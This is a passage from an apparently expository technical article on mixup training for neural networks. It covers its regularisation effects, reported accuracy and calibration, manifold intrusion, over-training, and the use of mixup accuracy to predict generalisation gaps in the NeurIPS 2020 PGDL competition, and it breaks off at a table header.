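$$R_3 = \frac{E[t^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\; \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\,\big[(x_j-x_i)^{\top}\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(x_j-x_i)\big]$$

R₂ is the easiest to interpret. It penalises the squared rate at which the log-odds change in the direction of each other training sample. It is never negative, and it gives the most weight to examples the network is unsure about.

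R₁ depends on how the network's output changes as a training image moves toward the average training image. For a photograph of a cat (y = 1), the factor p − y is negative, so R₁ adds to the loss when the log-odds of "cat" fall in that direction. The term shrinks as p approaches 1.

R₃ depends on the curvature of the log-odds. For a cat, it penalises log-odds that bend downwards and rewards those that bend upwards, so it does not simply straighten them. This agrees with the first derivation, where log(λ/(1−λ)) drops steeply and then levels off as the input moves away from the cat photograph, and so bends upwards.

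The result assumes that the loss has the form h(f) − yf for some function h, which covers logistic regression and cross-entropy. It also assumes that h and f are twice differentiable. ReLU networks are not twice differentiable at their kinks, but their curvature is zero everywhere else, so R₃ disappears and only the two gradient terms remain.

The expansion is also accurate only for small t, and an average of 1/3 is not small. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on the two-moons data, once with the exact mixup loss and once with the approximation, and the loss curves were close. This is only weak evidence that the approximation holds for deep networks on images. It fails for the zigzag network, whose log-odds are flat around the cat photograph, so all three terms are zero for the move towards the dog. Yet at the even blend the network gives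 "dog" a probability close to 1, and the mixup loss is about 3. The expansion misses this because it uses only the straight piece on which the cat photograph lies, so it describes behaviour close to a sample better than behaviour halfway to the next one.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, found a related decomposition at about the same time, but expanded around a different centre. They showed that mixup is equivalent to shrinking every input and label towards the training set average, then adding random disturbances with mean zero. At α = 1, each input and label moves a quarter of the way to the average, so with ten equally common classes, a one-hot label becomes 77.5% for the true class and 2.5% for each of the others. The disturbances, which affect inputs and labels together, again act as a penalty on the network's gradients.

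In this version, a mixup-trained network has learned a function of shrunken inputs, so a user should shrink the test inputs in the same way. Carratino and colleagues report that this one-line code change improved both accuracy and calibration.

### Test error and wrong labels

Mixup became popular because it lowered test error. Some of the original figures from Zhang and colleagues:

| Data and network | Test error, standard training | Test error, mixup |
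|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 passes through the data | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 passes through the data | 23.6% | 22.1% |

On ImageNet, longer training improved the mixup network by more than a percentage point but did not improve the standard network. Mixup did not raise the error on any of six small tabular datasets.

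Verma and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a longer schedule and five runs, and mixup lowered the error from 4.83% to 3.82%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 55.5% with standard training to 56.5% with mixup at α = 0.2, but fell to 44.2% at α = 2.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the training labels replaced at random. With 80% of the labels replaced, standard training ended with an error of 0.8% on the corrupted labels and a test error of 73.9%. Mixup with α = 32 ended with an error of 85% on the corrupted labels and a test error of 30.9%. With 20% of the labels replaced, mixup reduced the final test error from 16.6% to 6.4%.

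Part of the gap at 80% depends on when training stops. At its best point, the standard network had a test error of 36.5%, compared with 25.3% for mixup at its best. Mixup still did better, but the 43-point gap at the end of training mostly reflects late memorisation. Dropout at a high rate also helped, with a final error of 35.1%, and mixup with dropout reached 24.8%. These results are for the best of several settings of each method.

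Zhang and colleagues expected mixup to make wrong labels harder to memorise, reasoning that a network can learn blends of genuine examples more easily than it can memorise blends with random labels. A wrongly labelled photograph of a cat is an endpoint of tens of thousands of segments between training samples, and to memorise it under mixup, the network must match the blended labels along all of them. With α = 32, the network also hardly ever sees the photograph on its own. A sufficiently flexible network could still, in principle, fit the wrong labels.

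### Calibration

Mixup should improve calibration, since it trains the network to make less confident predictions between classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring the uncertainty of neural networks, lists it among methods that improve both calibration and task performance but require more computation during training.

In a recent comparison, Medina and colleagues trained a small network, MobileNetV2, to imitate a larger one on CIFAR-100, known as distillation, with and without blending the training images. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

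| Larger network | Calibration error without mixup | With mixup | Accuracy without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 82.8% | 86.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.1 | 3.6 | 79.6% | 81.1% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases and calibration improved in three. With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the larger network, the small network was underconfident even without mixup, and mixup couldn't help with that.

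Mixup risks making a network underconfident. Verma and colleagues measured the loss on test images, which depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the top class. On a dataset of house-number photographs, mixup lowered the error of PreAct ResNet-18 slightly, from 2.89% to 2.76%, but its probabilities got worse and the test loss rose from 0.136 to 0.212. One plausible reason is that the images are easy, so a confident network is usually right and the lower confidence that mixup teaches only raises its loss. The shrinkage that Carratino and colleagues describe would also have this effect. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup lowered the same network's test loss from 1.19 to 1.06.

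Mixup training doesn't guarantee good calibration. The straight-line target gives sensible probabilities for blended images, but users want them for real photographs, which are a different set of inputs.

### Mixup in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use mixup as a component alongside other methods. Medina and colleagues use it in distillation to supply the inputs on which a small network copies a large one. *SmoothOperator* (2026) combines it with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the true class to the others, to recognise inputs that belong to none of several similar known classes. The method sets the amount of smoothing from a margin for each image. For a blend of two images, averaging the margins and then computing the smoothing worked better than averaging the two amounts of smoothing in 11 of 12 comparisons.

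The distillation experiments also give a recent measure of linearity after training on blends. For every larger network, the small one departed less from linear behaviour at all values of λ. The improvement was largest for ResNet152V2, where the divergence at an even blend fell from 4.68 to about 3.9, which still leaves considerable non-linearity. But the experiment is a poor test of the derivation, which depends on mixed labels, because on CIFAR-100 the small networks learned only from the larger network's predictions, and those were themselves far from linear between samples.

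### Directions that the blends don't cover

Both derivations concern only the directions from one training sample to another. Adversarial examples are a good way to test other directions, because an attacker can choose any direction.

The simplest attack takes one step, changing each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Against this attack, Verma and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracy of 36.3% for a standard network, 71.5% for one trained with mixup and 77.5% for one trained with manifold mixup, which is a large gain for a method that wasn't designed for defence.

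Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the direction after each one. Verma and colleagues found that manifold mixup did not significantly improve robustness to these attacks. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with mixup on ImageNet. A one-step attack produced an error of 90.7% for the standard ResNet-101 and 75.2% for the mixup network, but with ten steps the errors were 99.9% and 99.6%. Mixup helped when the attacker built the images using a different network, lowering the error under the ten-step attack from 57.3% to 40.9%.

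Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved a bound that fits these results. For logistic regression, and for ReLU networks under some conditions, the expanded mixup loss is at least as large as the expanded loss under an attack of a certain size, so making the expanded mixup loss small also makes the expanded attack loss small. The conditions include that the network classifies every training example correctly. The size of the attack depends on the worst alignment, across the training set, between an example and the network's gradient at that example. In a small ReLU network trained on 100 random points, this worst alignment was 0.061 after training. At α = 1, the bound then covers attacks up to about 2% of the length of the shortest training input. Many points had much better alignment, several of them above 0.8.

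The term R₂ may explain why larger attacks get through. It penalises the gradient in each direction only in proportion to how much the training data vary in that direction. Photographs differ a great deal in broad patterns of light and colour, but very little in faint pixel-by-pixel noise. A network can therefore be extremely steep in a direction of faint noise and incur almost no penalty under mixup, and an attacker that takes several steps will find such a direction. Verma and colleagues similarly argue that interpolation covers only some of the directions around each sample, while the attacker can use any of them.

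Results on milder changes to the images are mixed. Verma and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and tested them on distorted ones. On test images rescaled to 140%, accuracy was 19.3% with standard training and 41.8% with mixup. On images randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees, mixup raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.6%. In the distillation experiments of Medina and colleagues, the small network that learned from ResNet152V2 did better than the baseline in heavy fog (56.0% against 46.9%), which lowers the contrast of an image much as blending does. It did worse on strongly pixelated images (35.7% against 40.0%).

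## When is the straight-line label wrong?

Mixup labels a blend by its position on the line between two training samples. This causes trouble only when real data of another class sit at the same place. For example, an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", while the real 8s in the training set are labeled "8".

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, called this problem manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as every image that shows a digit. Most possible arrangements of pixels lie outside it. Guo and colleagues assume that each valid input has exactly one label and that other inputs have none. Mixup can therefore assign any labels outside the manifold, and its straight-line labels restrict the network there without contradicting any data.

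The straight-line label is wrong when a blend of two classes falls on the data manifold. The blend is then a valid input and must have a one-hot label, but mixup gives it a label with weight on two classes. No function can match both labels, so the network underfits.

With the default α, mixup raised the error on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. The error rose from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST and from 28.5% to 29.4% on a 20% subset of CIFAR-100, although mixup helped on the full CIFAR-100. They then built a version with two extra networks. One sets the range of λ for each pair, and the other is trained to distinguish blends from real images, which discourages blends that look real. This version had the lowest error on all eight datasets. Without the second network, its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0% to 24.8%.

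These results fit the intrusion explanation but don't establish it. On CIFAR-10 the chosen values of λ averaged between about 0.48 and 0.51, and nearly even blends look least like photographs. The method clearly learned to avoid realistic-looking blends, but those blends didn't necessarily have wrong labels. For example, a blend that is 95% cat looks real, and its label is nearly right.

### Three points on a line

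Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the conflict is certain. It has three samples on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. Here λ is uniform (α = 1). As the previous section showed, the best prediction at a point is the average label of all the blends that land there.

Training draws two samples at random, which gives nine equally likely ordered pairs. Two kinds of pair produce blends between 0 and 1:

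| Pair | Probability | Length of segment | Probability per unit length | Weight of B in the label at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 with B at 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 2/9 | x |
| A at 0 with A at 2 | 2/9 | 2 | 1/9 | 0 |

The best prediction for B is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{9}\cdot x + \tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 0}{\tfrac{2}{9}+\tfrac{1}{9}} = \frac{2x}{3}$$

If only the A–B pair mattered, the prediction for B at position x would be x. The A–A pair moves the point where the predicted class switches to B from 0.5 to 0.75. Just beside B's own sample, the prediction for B is 67%, so the predicted class there is still correct.

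If the training set has three copies of each A sample, there are seven samples and 49 ordered pairs. Of these, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 are A–B pairs that join 0 to 1, a segment of length 1. Another 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 join 0 to 2, a segment of length 2, so they contribute 9 per unit length. The best predicted probability of B at a point x between 0 and 1 is then 6x/(6 + 9) = 0.4x. Just beside B's sample this is 40%, so the predicted class is A. With two copies of each A sample it would be exactly 50%. Extra copies of A don't cause this error in standard training, because a flexible network can still fit every sample.

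At exactly x = 1 the best prediction is still B with certainty, because blending B's sample with itself always gives that exact point, whereas other pairs spread their blends along whole segments and almost never hit it. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that this holds for every finite dataset if the prediction function may jump, so minimising the mixup loss also minimises the original loss. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only imitate the jump with a steep spike around the sample.

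They trained a small network with 512 hidden units on the three samples, without extra copies, to see what happens in practice.

| α | Probability of B at B's own sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% |
| 32 | 39.7% |
| 128 | 35.0% |

At α = 1 the result lies between 67%, the best prediction beside the sample, and 100%, the best prediction on it. At larger α, blends of the two A samples cluster around their midpoint, which is where B's sample is, while A–B blends cluster around 0.5 and 1.5. Near B's sample, this leaves A–A pairs, with probability 2/9, and B paired with itself, with probability 1/9, so a smooth predictor should give B a probability of about one third. The trained network came close to that, and it classified both A samples correctly at every α.

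### When mixup recovers the training labels

Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that if every training sample on a line segment between two others has the same class as both, the best mixup predictor gives each training sample its own label with certainty. This predictor is continuous at every training sample, so a network doesn't need a spike to match it.

A blend of two photographs hardly ever matches a sample of another class exactly, but it may come close to one. Chidambaram and colleagues made nearly even blends from a fifth of each of three datasets and measured the pixel distance from each blend to samples of any class other than the two it mixed. The smallest distances were 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. Distances to test images were slightly larger. They argue that deep networks can change their output steeply enough across such gaps to fit both the blend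 and the real sample. Consistent with this, they found that training on nearly even blends lowered training accuracy by less than 1%. They use these results to dispute Guo and colleagues' explanation of why mixup does worse at high α.

The distance check answers a narrower question than the one Guo and colleagues raised. It ignores the two parent classes, so a cat–dog blend that resembles a real dog wouldn't count. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what an image shows, since a blend can look like an 8 to a person and still be far from every 8 in the training set. The network can then fit all the training data and still learn something wrong about 8s. Still, the check makes it unlikely that collisions with actual training samples explain much of mixup's behaviour on these datasets.

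*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes reducing collisions by giving distant pairs less weight in the loss. In the example with three copies, the most distant pairs are the A–A pairs at 0 and 2. Cutting their weight to a third raises the prediction for B beside its sample from 40% to 67%. The paper describes a trade-off between bias and variance. In the extreme case, where each sample mixes only with itself, mixup becomes standard training.

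### A failure without a collision

Mixup can also move the optimum when no sample lies between two others. This happens in the previous section's logistic example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, where 25% of labels are positive at x = −1 and 75% at x = 1. Standard training gives p(x) = σ(x ln 3), where σ is the logistic function.

The gradient of the mixup loss with respect to the slope shows why mixup flattens this curve. For a blend of opposite inputs that lands at u, the average mixed label is t(u) = 1/2 + u/4, and the gradient is

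$$u\,\big(p(u) - t(u)\big)$$

The S-curve lies above the straight line between 0 and 1, so both factors are positive there, and below it between −1 and 0, so both are negative. Their product is therefore positive for every such blend except at u = 0. Pairs with equal inputs contribute nothing on average. A lower slope reduces the mixup loss, so the standard optimum does not minimize it.

The shift is tiny. The slope falls from 1.099 to about 1.087, and the prediction at 1 from 75% to about 74.8%.

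The same paper has a second example with three samples in the A–B–A arrangement. The target is 1 at −1 and 1, and 0 in the middle, and the model is b + wx² with squared error. Standard training fits all three samples exactly with b = 0 and w = 1. The mixup optimum is about b = 0.35 and w = 0.70, so the model predicts 0.35 in the middle instead of 0. Mixup worsens the fit much more here than in the first example because blends of the two outer samples can fall on the middle sample with a target of 1 instead of 0.

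For ordinary linear regression with an intercept, mixup doesn't change the fitted model. The mixup loss equals a constant multiple of the standard loss plus a term proportional to the square of the average error. Standard training already makes the average error zero, so the same fit minimizes both losses.

### Training for too long

If some mixed labels are wrong, a network that fits them better and better should eventually get worse on new data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such a decline in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs (passes through the data), using either the full training set or 30% of it, without flipping or cropping the images, and repeated each run ten times. On the full set, the mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling. It also fell on the 30% subset.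 Test accuracy did not decline this way under standard training.

Mixup stayed ahead of standard training for the first 400 epochs on the full training set. The turning point came earlier with smaller training sets and later with flipping and cropping. ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise. Let f_j(x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class j. They compare the class that is truly most likely for a blend x̃ with the class that mixup would assign, and bound the chance that the two differ:

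$$P(\text{wrong label}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_j \Big| f_j(\tilde x) - \big[\lambda f_j(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f_j(x_2)\big] \Big|$$

The bound is zero only where the true probabilities change linearly between the two samples. In the worst case, called manifold intrusion, the blend belongs to a third class, so the mixed label is wrong.

This argument holds only if every blend has a true class. Guo and colleagues say that inputs off the manifold have no label, which seems the more natural view for an equal blend of a frog image and a lorry image. If they are right, many of the labels that Liu and colleagues count as noise are arbitrary choices, neither right nor wrong.

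To explain the rise and fall, Liu and colleagues analyse a simpler problem, a regression with fixed random features in which gradient descent trains only the last layer. In a simplified case, their bound on the excess test error after time t has the form

$$a\,e^{-2kt} + b\,\big(1-e^{-kt}\big)^2$$

Here a depends on the pattern to be learned, b on the noise in the mixed labels, and k on the speed of learning. The first term shrinks as the model learns the real pattern, while the second grows as it fits the noise. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the sum falls from 1 to 0.20 and then rises to 0.25. The sum is only an upper bound on the error, so the error need not follow the same U shape. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a regression may not fully explain a classifier. In a toy regression, the measured test error followed a U under mixup, and it turned upwards sooner when they fixed λ at 0.5,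 where they expect the most noise.

They also switched from mixup to standard training partway through. Switching at the right time avoided the decline on CIFAR-10, switching very early gave little benefit, and switching late came after the damage. This supports the idea that the harm comes from fitting the blends late in training. It doesn't show that wrong labels cause the harm, since nobody measured how many of the CIFAR-10 blends had wrong labels.

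The result also limits what we can conclude from Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment. They stopped training their networks after 50 epochs, well before the decline began, and the close match with standard training was in accuracy on the training images.

### Decoding mixtures of sentences

Anyone can look at a blend of two images and judge its label, but mixup for text averages the lists of numbers that represent two sentences, and nobody can read the average. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn the average back into a sentence. They train a small adaptor to convert sentence representations from BERT, a language model often used for classification, into a form that a larger model, Llama 3 8B, can use as input. The larger model learns to reconstruct the original sentence. They then give it the average of two representations and read what it writes.

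Their examples come from TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they ask for.

| λ | First question (class) | Second question (class) | Decoded blend | Class of the decoded blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the state where the Battle of Bighorn took place (location) | the word for a newborn kangaroo (entity) | the name of a four-legged North American animal | entity |
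| 0.5 | what the Milky Way is (description) | the year of Mercury's discovery (numeric) | the name of "this planet" | entity |
| 0.9 | the average speed of Kentucky Derby horses (numeric) | the meaning of Phi Beta Kappa (description) | the average speed of a New York taxi | numeric |
| 0.9 | the state with the motto "Live free or Die" (location) | Elvis Presley's age at death (numeric) | the motto of the US Air Force | description |

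Kong and colleagues call intrusion "inside" when the decoded sentence belongs to one of the two original classes and "outside" when it belongs to neither. The second and fourth rows are outside cases, and the fourth shows that even a 90% weight on one question doesn't guarantee that the decoded sentence keeps its class. GPT-4o checked 100 blended TREC sentences for intrusion, which became rarer as one original gained weight. Kong and colleagues also trained a classifier on the decoded sentences, using a language model to assign each one a single class. These labels gave higher accuracy than the mixed labels at every λ they tried.

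In the third row, the mixed label is 90% numeric and the sentence is numeric, so the label is off by only ten percentage points. The decoder may also make intrusion look more common than it is. It learned to write proper questions, which nearly always have one class, so it is unlikely to turn a blend into a question that is half location and half entity. A classifier trained with ordinary text mixup receives the average itself, not the decoded sentence, and that average may not correspond to any sentence.

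### Network error or label error

A mixup test counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the expected label, but in the cases above the expected label can itself be wrong. This can badly mislead a tester who uses the seven-sample dataset, with three copies of each A, to compare a network that answers B between 0.5 and 1.5 and A elsewhere with one that answers A everywhere.

| | Answers B around 1 | Answers A everywhere |
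|---|---|---|
| Correct on the seven samples | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Correct on even blends of A at 0 and A at 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Correct on A–B blends, larger-share rule | 100% | 50% |

The even blends of the A samples are identical to B's sample, so the better network fails all of them. Mixing only within a class, as many testers do to avoid ambiguous labels, doesn't prevent this. Mixup training on this dataset also pushes a network towards the right-hand column, so a test with the same blends would count the mistake it learned as correct.

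Wrong labels do less harm to a comparison when they lower every network's score by the same amount, because the ranking doesn't change. They distort the comparison when better networks are more likely to recognise that a blend looks like a third class. For example, a good digit classifier may call the blend of a 1 and a 5 an 8, which is marked wrong, while a worse one answers 5 and is marked right.

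A tester can look for wrong straight-line labels by finding blends on which several independently trained networks agree with one another but disagree with the label. If the networks also do well on held-out data, the label is more likely to be wrong than the networks are, though networks trained on the same images can share mistakes. A blend of a frog and a lorry may have no correct label.

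## How does accuracy on mixed samples predict the generalisation gap?

Accuracy on mixed samples is a noisy measurement because some blends have a wrong expected label. It can still be useful if networks that do badly on blends also tend to do badly on new data. Checking this requires a large collection of trained networks with known generalisation gaps. Most of the evidence comes from one such collection, the PGDL benchmark, which a team led from Google built for the competition that Natekar and Sharma won.

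### The benchmark

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which entrants wrote a program that received a trained network and its training set and returned one number. Researchers call this number a complexity measure, and a good one is larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The program got no test images. The organisers also removed the dropout layers and any record of the optimiser, so entrants could read a network's depth and width from its design, but not its batch size or weight decay.

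The benchmark has 550 convolutional image classifiers in eight tasks (there is no Task 3). All networks in a task learned from the same dataset, and they differ in settings such as depth, dropout, weight decay and batch size. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, gives the range of test accuracy in each task:

| Task | Data | Networks | Type of network | Test accuracy |
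|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (public) | CIFAR-10 | 96 | VGG-like | 66.8–86.3% |
| 2 (public) | SVHN, photographed house numbers | 54 | Network in Network | 70.3–95.1% |
| 4 (development) | CINIC-10, small photographs | 96 | fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | 53.9–67.9% |
| 5 (development) | CINIC-10 | 64 | fully convolutional, without it | 25.3–66.7% |
| 6 (hidden) | Oxford Flowers | 96 | Network in Network | 58.4–73.9% |
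| 7 (hidden) | Oxford Pets | 48 | Network in Network | 44.8–51.8% |
| 8 (hidden) | Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothes | 64 | VGG-like | 90.4–93.6% |
| 9 (hidden) | CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops | 32 | Network in Network | 84.4–93.1% |

VGG and Network in Network are older convolutional designs. None of the 550 networks has the skip connections that most newer image classifiers use to let a signal bypass layers.

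The organisers trained every network until it reached at least 99% accuracy on its training images, so ranking the networks by generalisation gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

Entrants could see the test errors of the networks in the two public tasks, according to *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), a report by another entrant. For the two development tasks, they saw only the score their program received. The four hidden tasks decided the competition, and entrants learned their scores on those only after it ended.

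### How the CMI score works

A simple count of how often a measure ranks two networks correctly would be misleading. Suppose there are six networks, three shallow and three deep, and the deep ones generalise better. Someone submits a measure that is related to depth and to little else:

| Network | Layers | Generalisation gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 18 | 0.9 |
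| C | 6 | 16 | 0.7 |
| D | 12 | 10 | 0.2 |
| E | 12 | 8 | 0.1 |
| F | 12 | 6 | 0.3 |

The measure ranks 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, but nine of those 12 compare a shallow network with a deep one and could be ranked correctly by counting layers. Among the six pairs of equal depth, it ranks only three correctly.

The CMI score corrects for this by comparing networks that share some of their training settings. Jiang and colleagues compute it as follows:

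1. Choose two settings, such as depth and dropout, and sort the networks of a task into groups that share both. Task 2 has three depths, three dropout rates, two weight decays and three batch sizes, so this choice gives nine groups of six networks.
2. Within each group, compare every network with every other. Record whether the generalisation gap goes up or down from one to the other (V_g), and whether the measure goes up or down (V_m).
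3. For each group u, compute the mutual information between V_m and V_g, which is the amount that knowing one of them tells you about the other:

$$I(V_m; V_g \mid u) = \sum_{V_m,\,V_g} p(V_m, V_g \mid u)\,\log\frac{p(V_m, V_g \mid u)}{p(V_m \mid u)\,p(V_g \mid u)}$$

4. Average this over the groups and divide by the average entropy of V_g, the highest value the mutual information could have. The result lies between 0 and 1.
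5. Repeat for every other choice of two settings, keep the lowest result, and multiply it by 100.

An entry's final score was its average over the hidden tasks.

Step 3 becomes simple if each pair of networks counts in both orders and there are no ties. Both V_m and V_g are then "up" half of the time, and if a is the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly, the normalised result for a group is

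$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Pairs ranked correctly | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 53.1 | 100 |

The CMI score for the six networks is 27.8 without grouping and 8.2 after grouping by depth. Even 8.2 overstates how well the measure predicts the gap, since it ranked only half of the equal-depth pairs correctly. Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a measure is usually right or usually wrong, so ranking one of three pairs correctly among the deep networks adds as much to the score as ranking two of three correctly among the shallow ones. Mouton reports a rank correlation alongside the CMI score because the sign of the correlation shows the direction of the relation.

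The table also helps in interpreting the published scores. A score of 20 or 25 out of a possible 100 corresponds to ranking roughly three quarters of pairs correctly when the networks already share two settings. The conversion is rough because the share of correct pairs varies between groups.

The score is strict because it takes the lowest result. On the SVHN task, depth is the only setting that changes a network's architecture. The VC dimension, a classical measure of how much a type of model can memorise, depends only on the architecture, so it cannot distinguish networks of equal depth by their gaps, and it scored 0.00. Jiang and colleagues borrowed the procedure from methods for inferring causes, and they treat a high score as a sign that a measure is causally informative about generalisation. That is a strong claim, because the procedure fixes only two settings at a time. A measure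 that merely reflected a mixture of three settings could still score above zero, since the third would remain free to vary.

### Why the winners mixed within a class

Natekar and Sharma began with the idea that a network that generalises well should give the same answer when an image changes in a harmless way. They wanted changes that were data-agnostic and didn't push the images into regions not covered by training. They avoided flips, crops and colour changes partly because someone testing a finished network may not know which of these were used in training. A network trained on mirrored photographs will handle them well, whatever else it has learned, so it is hard to compare with one that wasn't.

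This was a real risk, because the organisers had altered some of the training images in three of the four hidden tasks. In Natekar and Sharma's trials on the two public tasks, the loss on ordinary altered images scored 1.54 on CIFAR-10 and 6.61 on SVHN, while accuracy on mixed samples scored 0.00 and 22.75. Mixing was therefore much better on SVHN but no better on CIFAR-10.

Natekar writes on his website that finding truly valid changes to an image would mean identifying the independent causes behind it, and he calls taking weighted averages the naive way to do this. An average changes many things at once, and a blend of two horse images can show a horse with eight legs.

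Natekar and Sharma mixed only images of the same class because, as far as they knew, the networks had never trained on mixed images. There is no reason to expect such a network to behave well halfway between a cat and a dog, and if every network fails there, the failures can't help to rank them. Networks are more likely to behave smoothly between two cats, so those that fail even there may generalise worse.

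This argument was too strong. Schiff and colleagues later got informative scores from different-class pairs by testing them at many mixing proportions. Ordinary networks may do badly on cat–dog blends overall, but some can still do better than others.

Same-class mixing works as a test even though Zhang and colleagues found no gain from it in training. The network has to learn something from a training example, and a blend of two cats labelled "cat" gives no information about the boundary between cats and dogs. A test example only has to be easier for networks that generalise well than for those that don't, and it helps if the right answer is clear, as it is for a blend of two cats.

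The training result suggests that the test is best suited to networks that have not trained on same-class blends. Such training presumably makes networks better at classifying blends, but it did not lower their test error, so high accuracy on blends would probably reflect that training rather than better generalisation. The same caution applies to ordinary mixup training, which includes some same-class pairs.

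### The procedure

The published code, in Natekar and Sharma's *Winning Solution of the NeurIPS 2020 Competition on Predicting Generalization*, does the following for each network:

1. Take ten batches of training images, each with ten times as many images as there are classes. For CIFAR-10 this is ten batches of 100.
2. In each batch, sort the images by class and average every possible pair within a class, with λ = 0.5. Ten images of a class give 45 blends.
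3. Run the blends through the frozen network and count a blend as correct if the predicted class is the shared label.
4. Compute the accuracy for each class, average over the batches and then over the classes, and subtract the result from 1.

The last step gives an error rate, because a complexity measure should be larger for networks with larger gaps. With κ classes, it is

$$C_{mix} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{c=1}^{\kappa}\frac{\text{misclassified blends of class } c}{\text{all blends of class } c}$$

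Averaging the class error rates gives each class the same weight, however many images it has. Natekar and Sharma sum the rates instead, which does not change the ranking of networks within a task.

For CIFAR-10, the procedure uses 1,000 of the 50,000 training images to produce about 4,500 blends. Each blend needs only one forward pass, so the procedure fitted easily within the competition's limit of about five minutes per network. Natekar and Sharma found that as little as 1% of the training data was enough for reasonable estimates across their measures. The 1% figure only makes sense for large datasets. Oxford Flowers has 2,040 training images in 102 classes, so the same procedure goes through the whole set about five times.

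In a small example, two networks, P and Q, correctly classify all their training images of cats, chickens and dogs. The tester takes four images per class and blends every pair from the same class, which gives six blends per class.

| Network | Cat blends wrong | Chicken blends wrong | Dog blends wrong | C_mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Q | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

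The test predicts that Q has the larger generalisation gap and therefore the lower test accuracy. It doesn't predict the size of either gap, so an error rate of 33% on blends doesn't mean that Q will misclassify 33% of new images. The competition scored only the ranking.

### The clustering index

The clustering measure that the winning entry multiplied by this error rate is the Davies–Bouldin index. For each class i, let S_i be the average distance of its representations from their centre, and let M_ij be the distance between the centres of classes i and j. The index is

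$$DB = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

A low index means tight clusters that lie far apart. Suppose the spreads are 1 for cats, 1 for chickens and 2 for dogs, and the centres are 4 apart for cats and chickens, 6 for cats and dogs, and 5 for chickens and dogs. Dividing the sum of each pair's spreads by the distance between their centres gives ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The largest ratio is 0.5 for cats and 0.6 for each of the other two classes, so the index, which is the mean of these three values, is about 0.57.

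Natekar and Sharma chose this index because it is a ratio of distances. Layers with more units usually produce larger distances, so a plain spread would be hard to compare between networks of different shapes, but a ratio largely cancels this effect. The index and the error rate on blends are both dimensionless, so they could multiply the two. If network P has an index of 2.4 and Q has 1.5, the products are 0.40 and 0.50, and Q still looks worse. If Q's index were 1.0, its product would be 0.33 and it would look better than P, reversing the ranking based on blend error alone.

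The index's score depends heavily on the layer. By itself, the index scored 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 7.98 on SVHN when computed on the first layer, and 25.22 and 22.19 when computed on the third layer from the end. Natekar and Sharma still used the first layer for the final entry because they didn't know what designs the hidden tasks would contain.

On Oxford Flowers, the index probably did not measure clustering in any normal sense. The published code computes it on 120 images at a time, whatever the number of classes. With 102 kinds of flower, about half of the classes in a sample would have only one image, and a single image has no spread. The index may still have been informative, but probably not for the reason Natekar and Sharma had in mind.

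### The scores

Natekar and Sharma reported the score for mixing alone only on the public tasks. Schiff and colleagues used the winners' code to compute it for the other six. "Margins" in the table is another of the winners' entries, which measures distances from mixed samples to the decision boundary.

| Task | Mixing alone | Mixing × clustering index | Margins on mixed samples |
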